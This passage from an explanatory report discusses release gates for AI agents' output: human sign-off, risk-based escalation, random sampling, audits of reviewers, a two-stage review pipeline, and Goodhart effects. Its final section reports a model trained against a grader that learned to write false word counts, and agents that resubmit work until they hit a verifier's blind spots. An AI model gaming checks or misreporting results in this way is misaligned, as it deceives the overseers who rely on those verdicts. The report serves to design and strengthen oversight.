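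#### Sign-off or formality?

One reason to require human sign-off is that someone who understands the customer may notice what a specification leaves out. Developers also report paying more attention to questions that a test suite can't settle. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

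A release decision should also involve accountability. Newman and colleagues note that the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project both require human review of every pull request. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents wanted credible validation of AI-written changes and a clearly accountable person behind them.

By contrast, the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. Critics of routine sign-off can point to the silent approvals at He's company. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) expects that, without an automated first pass, overloaded teams will have to accept that "human review becomes performative". A review done as a formality may be worse than no review, because everyone downstream believes that someone has checked the code.

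Adding AI review doesn't necessarily ease the load on human reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and the answers are self-reports, so the survey doesn't show that the tools have no effect. Respondents' preferred remedies included a round of checking by authors before asking a colleague for review.

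The evidence favours having people sign off on a small number of cases, with a specific question they can answer for each, such as "Was this customer entitled to a refund?" Reviewers who are simply asked to approve will mostly say yes by the three-hundredth request of the day.

### Choosing what to escalate

Sending more work to human reviewers can make the outcome worse because they get tired. Suppose 200 results arrive in a day and ten are bad. A tired reviewer who checks all 200 might catch 30% of the bad ones, or three. If a verifier instead selects 40 results, including eight of the bad ones, and the reviewer has time to catch 80% of those eight, the reviewer catches about six. These catch rates are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports the same pattern for approvals of agents' actions, with safety highest when the guard escalated only some actions.

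*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how some platforms divide decisions between people and AI agents. Microsoft argues for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either confirm an action or take back control to change its details first. The report also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often.

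Selecting results by risk means that nobody checks work that seems safe, so a gate should also send people a random sample of results that passed. Even a small sample quickly exposes a poor verifier. If 20% of released results are bad, as with the older verifier, 20 random results will include at least one bad one about 99% of the time.

Showing that a verifier is good takes more work. If a reviewer checks $n$ random results and finds none bad, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence. Sixty clean results are therefore compatible with a 5% error rate. *LabourCrew* uses a related rule to set the score a draft must reach:

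$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the error rate on $n$ labelled cases when the gate uses the threshold $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the highest rate the team will accept. With 20 labelled cases and no errors, the left side is still 4.8%. A team that wants a 1% limit needs at least 99 cases, and those cases have to resemble the work the gate will check later.

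A random sample of rejected work is also worth reviewing, because it lets a team estimate how many good results it is holding back.

#### Checking the reviewers

All of this depends on the person approving the release being able to recognise a bad result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. Review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same is also a warning sign. The paper also recommends that whoever approves the work should not benefit from its approval.

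*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a stronger test for AI companies. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or code, and the people responsible have to explain its design and behaviour without AI assistance. If they can't, they pause work on it, along with any release that depends on it, until they can. No one person has to understand everything, as long as the team does collectively. The proposal has no trial results yet. Because the audits would be slow, auditors would examine only a sample of the work.

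### Release processes in use

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), the pipeline's developers describe their own two-stage gate and report its error rates. When an agent changes the pipeline's code, automated checks run first, and then a reviewing model called the co-lead reads the change. The developers tested both stages on 65 changes with planted defects and 69 without.

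Together, the two stages stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The automated checks passed all 69 clean changes, but on their own they would have let most of the defects through. The co-lead then rejected 40 of the clean changes, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. At rates like these, the two stages would release about five bad results and hold back about 406 of the 700 good ones in the opening example of 1,000 claims.

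That trade is better than it sounds, because "clean" here only means without a planted defect. When the developers tried three GPT models as the reviewer, most of the models' objections to clean changes identified real weaknesses. Extra rounds of revision may be worth it for a scientific pipeline, where an unnoticed error could end up in a published result, but a shop that put its refunds through the same rounds would lose customers.

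Anthropic's practice relies less on people. Bodkin and colleagues relay an account by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, of the stages of AI adoption at companies. He places Anthropic at the third stage, where automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive act as guardrails, and people step in only for exceptions. The account they relay gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how much faulty code this process lets through.

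The company that He and colleagues studied also began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the study, which cut the wait for many of them. The stable quality figures mostly cover the period before that change, so they are weak evidence that automatic approval is safe. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that nobody has read.

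### Work that changes after approval

A verdict, like a test receipt, covers only the version that the verifier checked, so the release gate should store it with a hash of the work and cancel it when the hash changes. The gate can then rerun quick checks in full, while a human reviewer may need to read only the changes and whatever depends on them.

Two approved changes can also conflict. One might rename a function while the other adds a new call to it under the old name. Each passes its tests alone, but the combined program fails, so the gate has to test the version that will be released.

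A correct verdict can become outdated before release, even if the work stays the same, because the records it relied on can change. For example, a verifier may correctly approve a refund, but a colleague handling a phone call may refund part of the same order before the agent sends the money. The shop could then pay back more than the customer paid. When releasing a payment, the gate should repeat the checks that depend on current records and lock the order until the payment is complete.

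### When the producer learns from the verdict

A verdict becomes weaker evidence when the producer has repeatedly trained on the verifier's verdicts or revised its work to pass. Some of the rise in the pass rate will come from better work, and some from the producer finding what the verifier misses. This is a version of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a model trained against OpenAI's word-counting grader learned to write false counts after its sentences.

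A similar thing can happen without any training. An agent that resubmits its work after every rejection gets more chances to hit one of the verifier's blind spots. Limiting resubmissions helps, and so does feedback that explains the fault instead of only asking for another try.

A team can use one set of checks for training and feedback, and keep a second set that the producer never learns from. The second set might include hidden tests, a verifier built on different evidence, and human judgments of a random sample. If the pass rate rises on the first set but stays flat on the second, the producer has probably learned to satisfy the first set's verifier. Like a test set, the second set becomes less reliable if the team uses it to choose between versions of the producer, so the team needs to replace some of its checks from time to time.
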